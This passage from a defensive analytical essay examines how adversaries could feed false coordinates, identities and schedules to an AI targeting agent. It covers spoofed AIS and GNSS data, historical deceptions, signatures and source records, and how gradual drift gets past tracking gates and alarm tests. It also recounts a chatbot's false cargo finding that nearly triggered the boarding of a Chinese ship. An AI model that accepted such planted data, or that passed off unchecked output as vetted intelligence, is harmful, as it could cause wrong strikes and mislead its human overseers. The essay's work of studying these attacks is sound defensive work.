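I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and the bar means that the observer already knows the trusted inputs. In the paper's simplest example, a program takes one random bit from the attacker and one bit from the user, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The user knows their own bit and can work out the attacker's from the output, so the contamination is one bit.

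Clarkson and Schneider relate this to a simpler measure from Newsome, McCamant and Song, the logarithm of the number of outputs an attacker could produce. The two measures agree for a deterministic program if the attacker chooses some inputs and the rest are fixed. In *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, Chothia, Novakovic and Singh later built a framework that calculates Clarkson and Schneider's measures for small programs. For the coastal-box plan, counting the values by hand is enough. An adversary who can choose among N equally available values has log₂ N bits of influence.

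At a resolution of 10 metres, each 100 km side of the box has 10,000 steps, so the box has 100 million cells, and log₂ 100,000,000 is about 26.6. If a check confines the false position to within 1 km of the true one, about 31,400 cells remain, because the circle's area is about 3.14 million square metres and each cell covers 100 square metres.

| What the adversary chooses | Possible values | Influence in bits |
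|---|---|---|
| Position anywhere in the box | 100,000,000 | 26.6 |
| Position within 1 km of the true one | about 31,400 | 14.9 |
| Sailing time, to the minute, within one day | 1,440 | 10.5 |
| Identity, hostile or not hostile | 2 | 1 |

Bits that recur across separate uses of the same value count only once. The plan uses the position in lines 4, 5 and 7, but the adversary chooses it only once, so the total is 26.6 bits, not three times that. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about a program that reveals the last bit of an attacker's number in one run and the last two bits in the next. The total is two bits, because the second run repeats the bit revealed by the first.

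They also define a measure called suppression, for the information lost about the correct output. A track eight kilometres off counts under both measures, because the nomination contains the position the adversary chose instead of the ship's real one. When a ship wrongly appears as neutral, suppression is the main effect, because no nomination arrives.

Neither measure accounts for how the result is used. Clarkson and Schneider say so explicitly for contamination, which measures the amount of contaminant in the output and "not what the user does with the output". In targeting, that use is what matters. The one bit in the last row of the table can trigger a strike, and the position carries 14.9 bits whether or not the circle of 31,400 cells contains a hospital.

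### The worst value that passes

In *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld say integrity can mean either that trusted outputs don't depend on untrusted inputs or that some stated condition always holds. The coastal-box agent's nominations have to depend on the feed, so it can have integrity only in the second sense, through conditions such as "every nominated position lies inside the box". An assessor can then ask what an adversary could do while meeting all of those conditions.

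Call the admissible set A. It contains every value of an argument that would pass all the checks in force. Let L(v) be the loss if the agent acts on the value v, in whatever unit the defender chooses. The worst-case loss is the largest loss that any admissible value can cause:

```
W = max L(v)   for v in A
```

The three invented layouts below show how W differs from a count of bits. In all three, a strike follows every nomination, so W covers the damage before any human review. The damage score is 0 for hitting the intended target, 1 for empty water, 200 for a ferry and 1,000 for a hospital. To keep the sums simple, a weapon damages only the cell it hits.

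| Layout | Values in A | Bits | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy boat alone on open sea; position may be anywhere in the box | 100,000,000 | 26.6 | 1 |
| Enemy boat 600 m from a hospital; position may be up to 1 km off | about 31,400 | 14.9 | 1,000 |
| Ferry at a known position; identity may be hostile or not hostile | 2 | 1 | 200 |

The layout that gives the adversary the most values to choose from has the smallest worst-case loss. The ferry layout offers only two values, and one of them causes a loss of 200.

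The formula uses the maximum because an adversary chooses the value. Suppose the hospital covers 100 metres by 100 metres, or 100 of the 31,400 cells. If the position error were random, with every cell equally likely, the average loss would be about 4. An adversary who wants the hospital hit picks one of its 100 cells, and the loss is 1,000. An average that works well for faulty equipment is therefore a poor measure of the loss that deception can cause.

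W is also a better measure than bits of how much a check helps. If a stricter check reduces the circle's radius from 1 km to 700 metres, about half the cells disappear and the position loses about one bit, but the hospital is still inside the circle, so W stays at 1,000. Reducing the radius again, to 500 metres, removes about one more bit, but this time the hospital falls outside the circle and W drops to 1.

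The calculation also works for a list. Suppose the agent handling the 40 tracks may task sensors but not nominate targets. An adversary who controls every track's identity can choose any combination of hostile and not hostile. That is 40 bits, more than the adversary gets from choosing a position anywhere in the box. If L counts only lost camera time, W is 400 minutes. That is a serious waste of a scarce sensor, but most commanders would rather accept it than give an adversary the one bit that controls a strike on the ferry.

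Bits do have one practical advantage, since an assessor can count them without a map. W is only as accurate as the defender's knowledge of the area, and it leaves out a clinic that is missing from the map. People will also disagree about the losses. And if every admissible set along a populated coast contains a school, W may be the same for all of them, however good the checks are. The assessor then needs to know how much of each set is dangerous as well as how bad its worst value is.

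Assessing one argument at a time can also miss the worst case. A pier may be empty at three in the morning and crowded at nine, so the danger depends on position and time together. For `nominate`, A should therefore contain combinations of position, identity and time, including any false time that comes with a false position.

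## How adversaries supply false coordinates, identities and schedules

The worst-case loss W assumes an adversary who can put any admissible value into the feed. Real adversaries have less choice. A state that interferes with satellite navigation shifts the reported positions of many ships at once, a tanker's crew can falsify only their own ship's data, and a double agent can report only what his handlers will believe.

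Adversaries also have different goals. To cause a wrong strike, an adversary has to get a harmful value into a nomination that a human then accepts. Preventing a right strike is easier, because making a missile boat appear neutral or in the wrong place may be enough. Tying up sensors or using up munitions is easier still, since a false track only has to prompt a response.

### Ship positions

Most large ships, and all passenger ships, must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity and position. The position comes from the ship's own satellite-navigation receiver. Shore stations and satellites pick up the broadcasts, and companies combine them into worldwide feeds that governments use.

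A false position can enter this chain in two places. Outside interference can deceive the receiver, so that an honest crew broadcasts a wrong position, or the crew can falsify the broadcast while the receiver works correctly. In a track feed, either kind of false position can look like any other ship's.

The best measurement of outside interference comes from Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. They examined broadcasts from more than 367,000 ships between late November 2024 and early February 2025, looking for places where many ships appeared to move in physically impossible ways. They found 31 such places, including parts of the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz, and judged the evidence of spoofing strong in at least 22. The median episode lasted 40 minutes, though 68 episodes lasted more than a day.

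Raymaker and colleagues' method seldom raises false alarms. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, it flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand at the median port. But it excludes displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour and anything that affects only one ship, so they call their figures a lower bound. A false track meant to mislead a targeting staff would probably look more like these excluded cases.

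In May 2025 the *MSC Antonia*, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea and was stuck for more than five weeks, the costliest known result of false position data. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false positions in the same place in January, so the interference had been going on for months before the ship ran aground.

Navigation interference also accompanied the wars in the Gulf. In June 2025, during Israel's strikes on Iran, a supertanker vanished from its captain's navigation screen while its managers saw its position shown as a hilltop near an Iranian gas field. Bloomberg Government's *Electronic Warfare Crashes Global Shipping’s Navigation Systems* (2025) reports that ships suffered such interference thousands of times during the conflict. In JMIC (2025), the Joint Maritime Information Center, a multinational naval body that advises merchant shipping,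 noted another rise in early October. On 10 March 2026, in the second week of the American campaign against Iran, JMIC (2026) reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, affecting several hundred vessels and other maritime assets. By 7 May, JMIC was describing the interference as sporadic and localised.

JMIC's count includes degraded signals as well as false positions, so it does not measure spoofing alone. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that about 1,100 ships were affected and that some appeared at airports and over a nuclear power plant. Observers would soon recognize those positions as false. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, describes ships that appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were not. These false courses are harder to detect when looking at one ship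 at a time, and they can also lead to false identities.

These figures can't be combined into one series, because the scholarly measurement covers a single winter and the official advisories cover particular days. The only long series comes from Pole Star, which sells maritime intelligence. According to ExecutiveBiz (2026), its analysts counted fewer than 200 spoofing incidents a day between 2022 and mid-2024 and regularly more than 400 a day by 2026, with peaks above 1,100. They published the figures in an article where they argued that the US Coast Guard should use more commercial data. The upward trend fits the other evidence, but the counts are somewhat doubtful because spoofing is hard to tell from faulty data. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a paper on a prototype detection tool, reports that the tool also flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data faults.

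All of this evidence concerns civilian broadcasts. It shows that false positions reach feeds that governments use, but not that one has reached a target list. A military radar that can detect the ship will still show its true position. The danger is greatest where the broadcast is the only report of the ship's position, or where fusion software has already blended it into a track.

Not every false position is meant to deceive whoever reads it. Raymaker and colleagues hypothesise that some interference, such as that near Gaza, spills over from air defence. If so, the interference was meant to prevent drone and missile strikes, and the false ship positions are a by-product.

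### The V-1 reports of 1944

People can supply false coordinates too. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1's guidance was crude, and the Germans couldn't tell whether the bombs were systematically overshooting or falling short. They asked a spy in Britain, code-named Garbo, whom they trusted but who worked for the British, to report where the bombs landed.

The blogger telescoper (2014) explains in *Doodlebug Summer* that Garbo couldn't invent impacts because some bombs hit well-known places and others carried radio transmitters that showed the Germans where they came down. He therefore sent accurate reports, but only of bombs that fell north-west of London. The British hoped the Germans would conclude that their bombs were overshooting and shorten the range, so that later ones fell short of the centre.

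Garbo sent only true coordinates and deceived by leaving others out, so checking each report separately would not have revealed the deception. An agent that corrects for an apparent error using only the readings it receives could be misled in the same way.

Sources disagree about how much the deception achieved. Norman Holmes Pearson, who worked in wartime counter-espionage, credits the double agents with saving "hundreds and thousands of lives" in his foreword to Masterman (1972), *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*. J. C. Masterman, whose committee managed the agents, made a similar claim, which Thompson quotes in *Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?*. Both men were praising their own field. The history blog RAF Overlord (2021) attributes the small number of bombs that reached London to air defences and the V-1's failings.

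These claims are partly about different things. In a week that telescoper takes as typical, the Germans launched 768 bombs, the defences destroyed 462, and 158 fell on London. Only about a fifth reached London because of the defences and faulty bombs, and the deception could affect only where that fifth fell.

Even there, the bombs may already have been falling short, in which case Garbo could at most discourage a correction. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British wartime intelligence, recalled in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978) that the Germans had radio fixes showing that their bombs fell short, but trusted the agents instead. If Jones was right, the deception worked even against accurate sensor data. The number of lives saved is much less certain, because it depends on how well the Germans would have corrected their aim without Garbo.

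A false coordinate that prevents one strike can cause another, and the people who live at the new aim point may have had no part in the deception. Flying Bombs and Rockets, an enthusiast's history site, recounts that the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, objected to choosing which neighbourhoods the flying bombs would hit, and that military advisers answered that a bomb would kill more people in the dense centre than in the suburbs.

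### False flags and decoys

The tanker *Skipper*, which the US Coast Guard boarded in December 2025, had falsely claimed to be registered in Guyana, according to US authorities. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) confirmed three episodes in 2025 in which the tanker broadcast a false position. Someone who controls a ship's broadcasts can therefore falsify its identity and position together, and the two will be consistent.

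States also hide ships this way. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Under the Radar* describes how vessels of China's maritime militia, which takes part in the country's territorial disputes, disappear from commercial ship trackers or appear on them under false identities. Invalid or implausible identity numbers make up 74,313 of the 280,123 incidents in Pole Star's data, or about 27%. In the coastal box, an adversary would mostly use a false identity to prevent a correct strike. A plainly invalid number should at least arouse suspicion, but a valid one copied from a fishing boat might not.

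A decoy is a cheap object built to resemble a valuable one. Its recorded position is usually accurate, but its identity is false. The deception takes place in the physical world, before any sensor takes a reading, so a second camera image may only show the same convincing dummy.

In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in a few weeks. The count came from the side that built the decoys, and such wartime claims are hard to check. Russia has since mixed unarmed drones with armed ones in its attacks on Ukraine so that the defenders spend ammunition on both.

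A decoy meant to use up the other side's munitions succeeds whenever that side finds it easier or safer to shoot than to check the target, even if not everyone is fooled. An agent that nominates targets faster than people can examine them would make shooting without checking more likely.

### The USS Vincennes

The deceptions described so far hid something, spoiled someone's aim or wasted ammunition. The best documented strike on a wrong target involved no deception. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The missiles hit just over seven minutes after the first radar contact.

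The crew had identified the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes one likely cause. An operator using the ship's equipment for querying aircraft transponders received a military reply that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that reply, which may well have come from another aircraft. The operator had aimed the equipment at Bandar Abbas, the shared civil and military airfield that the airliner had just left, and the setting didn't follow the airliner as it flew away. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, thinks the reply most likely came from an F-14 on the ground.

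The track number also changed, as the investigation's timeline shows:

| Time (GMT) | What happened to the track numbers |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | *Vincennes* reports the airliner as track 4474 |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS *Sides* reports it as 4131; *Vincennes*'s system merges the two, keeps 4131 and drops 4474 |
| 06:51 | The British warship HMS *Manchester* uses 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles away |
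| 06:54 | *Vincennes* fires at 4131 |

In the last minute or so before firing, several of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. The ship's radar data showed it climbing steadily, past 12,000 feet by the time of firing. Cox states as fact that the captain asked about 4474, the aircraft's old number, and received an answer that was correct for a different aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study whose title misspells the ship's name, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation. The official investigation never reconciled the reports of a descent with the data.

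Cox's explanation of a mix-up is a good one, but nobody has proved it. An operator recalled the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 knots, which is close to the 448 knots the friendly aircraft was doing when someone on *Vincennes* called it up on a console. The airliner was flying at 380. But the person who called up the friendly aircraft looked at it for only five seconds, and investigators couldn't recover what the captain and two senior officers had selected on their own displays.

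The F-14 report may not have decided the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that the crew would probably have acted the same way without it, because they had already marked the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". He was defending the captain, so his view warrants some caution. If he was right, that label did more harm than either mix-up.

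The coastal-box plan would avoid the track-number problem because line 7 takes the position and identity from the same record. But an agent that noted the track number, did other work and looked the number up again later could receive an accurate position for a different object, even from a source that deserved its trusted label.

### Intercepted messages and what a reader gives away

An adversary can supply a false schedule without deceiving a sensor, because a message that was false when written can still be intercepted perfectly. In 1943 the British left false letters on a corpse that washed up on the Spanish coast. Pearson's foreword describes how the letters persuaded the German high command that the next Allied landing would be in Sardinia rather than Sicily. A false plan like this prevents the right response by sending forces to wait in the wrong place.

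Adversaries also send true messages to make their false ones credible. Garbo sent his handlers genuine news of the Normandy landings, as telescoper recounts, while helping to persuade them that the main attack would come at the Pas de Calais. A source's good record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the source may have built it up for a single later lie.

In May 1942, the American navy used a false message to confirm where Japan planned to attack. Its codebreakers in Hawaii knew the target was a place Japan called AF. They believed AF was Midway, a small American atoll in the Pacific, but officers in Washington had doubts. On instructions sent by undersea cable, the garrison at Midway radioed an uncoded message that its water plant had broken down. Japanese intelligence intercepted the message and reported as fact, in its own code, that AF was short of water. The Americans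 read that report, which confirmed the target. In June, their carriers were waiting near Midway and sank four Japanese carriers.

The false report of a water shortage at Midway harmed the Japanese only because they repeated it over a channel the Americans could read. The British had the same advantage with their double agent Garbo. They learned from decrypted German messages which of his reports the Germans believed, and adjusted the next ones accordingly.

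An agent can give away as much by acting. If the coastal-box agent sends a drone to a position where only a false track has ever placed a ship, whoever planted the track can watch the drone arrive and learn that the agent accepted it. The agent's acceptance of a false sailing time stays hidden for longer, because the plan only puts the time in the nomination. But if aircraft turn up at that hour, the enemy's staff learn that somebody intercepted their schedule and believed it. A human staff might hold back to protect the source, but the agent runs the same seven lines every time, which makes it easier for the enemy to test.

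### Evidence from language-model agents

No adversary is publicly known, as of October 2026, to have misled a language-model agent in military use with a false value. *The Data Is the Target*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes the closest incident. The US military came close to an armed boarding of a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe, mistakenly, that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system could use both intercepted signals and open sources. The article doesn't say that the system was a language model or that anyone planted the data.

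The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has happened. Armed forces have only recently begun to field such agents, and both sides would have reasons to keep a successful deception secret. The victim might not even recognise it. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, lists spoofed sensors among the likely attacks on military AI and warns that staff may struggle to tell foreign interference from an ordinary system failure. A memorandum on data poisoning by the Israeli research institute INSS (2026) adds that the person using an AI system's output may never see the material planted upstream. An investigator would have to trace a bad nomination back through the agent, the track and the feed to a reading that may no longer exist.

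## What labels and signatures prove about a value

Once the coastal-box agent is allowed to nominate a position from the track feed, somebody has endorsed that position by deciding that an untrusted value is good enough for a trusted use. Endorsement changes the label from U (untrusted) to T (trusted) but does not change the latitude or longitude.

An endorsement is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for it. These usually concern where and when a value originated, such as a valid signature, a record of the sensor that produced it, or a recent date. All of these are useful, but a position can have all three and still be false.

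### Clark and Wilson's rule

The best-known early rule for endorsement comes from commerce. In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military computer security concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. They divided a system's data into constrained items, which the integrity rules cover, and unconstrained items, such as whatever a clerk has just typed in. Only certified procedures may change constrained items. If such a procedure P takes an unconstrained item as input, it has to convert the item into valid data or reject it, whatever the item contains:

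```
for every input u:   P(u) = a valid constrained item, or P(u) = reject
```

Ordinary software can meet this rule for a track's position. P could accept any point that lies inside the box and on water, and reject everything else, including stray text and missing numbers. Line 6 of the plan is harder, because `extract_time` is a language model and nobody can certify how it will handle every possible text. A small program placed after the model can check that the answer is a time in the coming week, but the model may still have taken the wrong time from the schedule.

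Clark and Wilson allowed for data that is valid but false. *Commercial Security*, a text on the website of Cambridge University's computer laboratory, explains that their model treats a company's data as a description of things outside the computer. Auditors can check the stock list by counting the stock in the warehouse. An armed force can't inspect an enemy missile boat, so its closest equivalent to a stock count is a reading from a second sensor.

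### Who decides to endorse

Later work on information flow adds a condition, which is that the adversary must not control the decision to endorse. Suppose a badly written agent accepted positions like this:

```
if track.remarks* contains "verified":
    position = endorse(track.position*)
```

An outsider can write the remarks, so an outsider decides which positions become trusted. The program-counter label pc, which SPA uses to track untrusted decisions, prevents this. Endorsement raises the label of the value but leaves pc alone, so the label of the result is:

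```
ℓ(result) = T ⊔ pc
```

Inside the branch pc = U, because the condition came from the feed, and the position stays untrusted.

Taken literally, this rule would also forbid useful tests. "Endorse the position if it lies inside the box" branches on an untrusted position, so it would fail in the same way. Some language designers solve this by making the test part of the endorsement and having trusted code fix the test before any data comes in. The adversary can still supply a value that passes, but can't replace the test with an easier one. The values that pass make up the admissible set.

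Robust declassification is a similar condition for secrets. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally describes it as requiring that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches. The paper gives `p := u * s` as a violation. If u is an untrusted number, s a secret one and p public, someone who controls u can set it to 0 to keep the secret hidden, or to 1 to publish it. Costa and colleagues note that their rule for consequential actions amounts to a form of robust declassification, because under it the agent releases secret data only in a trusted context, where the release "can be assumed to be intentional".

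These guarantees weaken once a program endorses anything. According to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), previous definitions of robust declassification forbade all endorsement. The paper's definition permits some endorsements but does not apply to a program that endorses a value the attacker may have influenced and then declassifies it. The coastal-box agent does much the same when it accepts a false position and then sends a drone there in plain view.

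Another condition, transparent endorsement, deals with a different problem from false values. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines it as a guarantee that secrets influence neither the value endorsed nor whether the endorsement happens. It would stop a bidder in a sealed auction from copying a rival's bid without being able to read it. A liar who makes up a position knows what it says, so the lie meets the condition. Read strictly, the condition would even stop the defender from requiring a secret radar's confirmation before accepting a track, because the secret reading would then determine what the agent trusts. Most commanders would want the confirmation anyway and accept the small leak of information.

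### What a signature covers

A digital signature is a short string that the sender computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it:

```
verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid
```

A valid signature shows that the signer held the private key and that nobody has altered the message since it was signed. This is strong evidence of origin, as long as the owner has kept the key secret. The check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, so a ship's real position can't affect the result.

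A signature also covers only the step at which it was applied. If fusion software combines a radar reading with a ship's own broadcast and signs the resulting track, the signature shows that the track came from that software, but not who sent the broadcast.

Satellite navigation has the same limit, though it is less obvious. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time, and the receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. In July 2025 Europe's Galileo became the first global system to let civilian users authenticate these messages, through a service called OSNMA. The satellite sends a short code calculated from the message with a secret key, then discloses the key about half a minute later. The receiver recalculates the code and confirms that the key belongs to a series signed by Galileo's operators. A forger can't use the disclosed key, because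 the receiver no longer accepts new codes made with it. To enforce this, the receiver needs its own roughly correct clock.

OSNMA proves that the orbit and time data came from Galileo. It does not authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a genuine message arrives one microsecond late, the satellite seems 300 metres further away than it is, and the message still passes authentication. Europe has been developing a second Galileo service that also protects part of the ranging signal. Civilian GPS has no authentication in regular service, although an American experimental satellite, NTS-3, went into orbit in August 2025 to test an authentication method called Chimera. Military GPS signals use encrypted codes and are much harder to imitate.

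Even if a ship received only authentic navigation signals, it would still report its position over AIS, the ships' broadcast system, which has no authentication. The transponder sends an identity number that somebody programmed into it, and receiving stations accept any message in the right format. Signatures would be awkward to add because a standard position report is 168 bits long and a common type of signature is 512, so the signature would take about three times as much radio time as the report. Every ship would also need a key that receivers worldwide could recognise.

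Signed broadcasts would stop an outsider from transmitting under another ship's number. They would not have corrected the mass displacements in the Black Sea and the Gulf, where honest crews would have signed the wrong positions their receivers gave them. The tanker *Skipper*'s false claim to be registered in Guyana might have failed if Guyana had to issue the key, but a crew with a valid key from any country can still sign a false position.

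### Five kinds of failure

Signatures are often used with source records and age limits. A source record is attached to a value and lists where the value came from and each step that changed it. An age limit rejects any value older than a set time. The table shows how the three safeguards perform against five causes of wrong values.

| What went wrong | Signature | Source record | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
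| Forged message | catches it | catches it only if the record is signed | misses it, unless it is an old message sent again |
| Compromised sender | misses it | misses it, but helps afterwards | misses it |
| Genuine sensor deceived by the scene | misses it | misses it, but shows which sensor to doubt | misses it |
| Outdated record | misses it | reveals it if the record gives the date of observation | catches it if the limit counts from observation |
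| Misread document | misses it | warns the reader and points to the original | misses it |

A forger who can invent a message can also invent its source record, so an unsigned record adds little protection. The forger can also defeat an age limit by writing in the current time. If someone records a genuine signed message and resends it the next day, the signature is still valid and only the age limit can block it. This works only if the signature covers the time.

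A sender is compromised when an adversary has taken over its computer or signing key. A compromised radar station's false tracks, for example, carry valid signatures and source records that name the right station. Once somebody discovers the break-in, staff can use those records to find every nomination that depended on that station.

If a camera photographs a wooden copy of a rocket launcher, the result passes all three safeguards. The camera is genuine, its record is accurate and the image may be only a minute old. An analyst can see from the record that the identification rests on one camera, which is a reason to check it with a different sensor.

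A signature on a five-year-old entry is normally still valid, even if the facts have changed since. The age limit works only if it counts from the time of observation, because copying an entry into a new database can give it a new date. The right limit also depends on the object. A ship at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour, more than a third of the width of the coastal box, while a building doesn't move but its use can change. In the 2026 strike at Minab, Iran, the outdated record reportedly came from a trusted source.

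Misreading a document differs from the other failures because the document itself may be accurate. Costa and colleagues point out that language models make mistakes even when all the data they receive is trusted. A signature on an intercepted schedule covers only the schedule, not the time a model extracted from it. If the agent then signs its own output, the mistake also carries a valid signature. Age limits don't help because the misread value is new. Only the source record can show a reader that a model produced the claim from the document, and the reader still has to check the claim against the document.

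### The Chinese ship

The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, mentioned earlier, began with an error of this last kind. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military as intelligence. CNN relied on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to its questions.

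The claim started when a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to Hindustan Times's account of CNN's story. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent the report out. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was carrying.

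The military began to act on the false report, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. All four sources described the move to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot to produce it, and called the operation off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

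None of the accounts alleges that an adversary planted anything. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the finding a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. The public facts could also mean that the model misunderstood a real entry in the manifest. In either case, the false value arose between the source and the report, so a signature on the original intelligence could not have revealed it.

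A source record attached to the chatbot's answer might have looked like this:

```
claim:        the cargo is components for a nuclear weapons programme
produced by:  chatbot, answering an analyst's question
based on:     intelligence on the ship's manifest; signals intelligence; open sources
```

Under the join rule, anything made from this answer would have inherited its warning label, even after repeated rewording or reformatting as a report. The actual report apparently carried no such warning. The Maritime Executive describes it as "formatted like any other", and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says military decision-makers are accustomed to treating the standard format as reliable. The format therefore worked as an endorsement, raising people's trust in the claim although, as far as the accounts show, nobody had tested it first.

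Clark and Wilson also wanted businesses to separate duties, so that the person who enters a transaction can't approve it. In CNN's account, the process lacked this separation, because the same analyst asked the question, accepted the answer and distributed the report.

A signature on the finished report would have been valid, since a real analyst had sent it and nobody had altered it. The report was also new enough to pass any age limit. Officials stopped the operation because they found out how the report was produced, which a source record would have shown them at the start. The chatbot's involvement did not prove the claim false, but it was a good reason to re-examine the cargo before boarding the ship.

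A useful record for such a report would name the particular claim a model produced and the document it came from, so that a reader could compare the two. For the sailing time in the coastal box, the agent could keep the sentence from the intercepted schedule that the model used. Marking every such report "AI-assisted" would be a poor remedy, because almost every report would soon carry the mark if the Pentagon meets the aim of its January 2026 AI strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models.

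Analysts may not write such records reliably by hand. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian retelling of CNN's story, reports that some older intelligence officials believe AI has put analysts under pressure to issue reports faster. Several sources also thought younger analysts tended to trust the tools without questioning them enough. An analyst in a hurry who trusts the chatbot has little reason to record that it supplied the answer, so the software would have to attach the record automatically and keep it attached when the text changes format.

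## Testing a value against other sensors and earlier readings

Signatures and source records don't show whether a ship's reported position is true. To find out, a defender has to compare it with something else, such as the ship's earlier positions, another sensor's report or a later event. The result depends on the reported position, so the comparison can shrink the admissible set.

### How far a reading may stray

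Tracking software already runs one such test. Before each new reading, it predicts where the object should be from the object's last position and speed. If the reading lies too far from the prediction, the software ignores it. The limit is called a gate, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual form:

```
m² = (z − z̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − z̄)      accept the reading if m² is below the threshold
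```

Here z is the reading, z̄ is the predicted reading, and S describes how far apart the two should normally be, given the sensor's noise and the uncertainty of the prediction. If the expected error is the same to the east and to the north, with a standard deviation of σ on each axis, the formula becomes:

```
m² = (east difference² + north difference²) / σ²
```

For a reading made up of two numbers, a threshold of about 9.21 accepts 99% of genuine readings. If σ is 50 metres, the gate accepts anything within 50 × √9.21, or about 152 metres, of the prediction. The formula in *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) gives this gate an area of about 72,300 square metres. At 10-metre resolution that is 723 cells, or about 9.5 bits of influence, compared with 26.6 bits for the whole coastal box.

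A single reading eight kilometres from the predicted position would fail this test by a wide margin. But the prediction comes from the track's earlier readings, so if the track started eight kilometres off, later readings with the same displacement will pass.

The 99% applies only to genuine readings. A gate has no fixed chance of rejecting a false one, because the adversary chooses the value. The gate also widens when the software hasn't had a reading for a while, since the prediction becomes less certain. If σ grows to 500 metres during a gap in coverage, the next reading can be 1.5 kilometres from the prediction and still pass.

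A defender could lower the threshold, but the gate would then reject more genuine readings. The 2026 survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* describes a study that compared satellite positions with data from a device's motion sensors. The differences grew under spoofing, but also when the satellite signals were weak or had bounced off nearby surfaces.

Gating can also mislead a person who reviews a track afterwards. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that any statistic computed after the gate covers only the readings that passed. A track can therefore look reliable because the software discarded the readings that contradicted it, so the reviewer should also ask for the rejected readings.

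### Small steps that add up

When a reading passes the gate, the software moves its estimate only part of the way towards the reading. The fraction is called the gain. With a gain of 0.3, the most that one false reading can shift the track is:

```
0.3 × 152 m ≈ 45 m
```

The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the gate moves with it. The defender has to allow for up to about 45 metres of drift per update, which adds up to 450 metres after ten updates and about eight kilometres after 180, even if every reading passes the gate. At one update every ten seconds, 180 updates take half an hour.

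This is an upper limit for a track that receives no genuine readings. Genuine readings pull the estimate back, and if every second reading is genuine, the drift in this example levels off at about 150 metres. At that distance, the genuine readings lie at the edge of the gate, and the software starts to reject some of them. Once it rejects most of them, too few get through to correct the false track.

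Control engineers have studied how far an adversary can push an estimate without raising an alarm. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) assumes an attacker who knows the system and its alarm test perfectly, so its result is an upper bound on what real attackers can do. Some of the attacks studied raise no alarms, while others raise them at the usual false-alarm rate. For the second kind, *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) finds that the strict outer bound is "the entire state space", so it uses a bound that leaves out unlikely cases. If staff are used to a certain number of false alarms, the alarm test therefore sets no hard limit on the error this kind of attack can cause.

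*Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) reports that the hidden error stays bounded in the long run if the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. That may help with a chemical plant held at a set temperature, but not with a ship, because nothing draws a ship back to a particular position.

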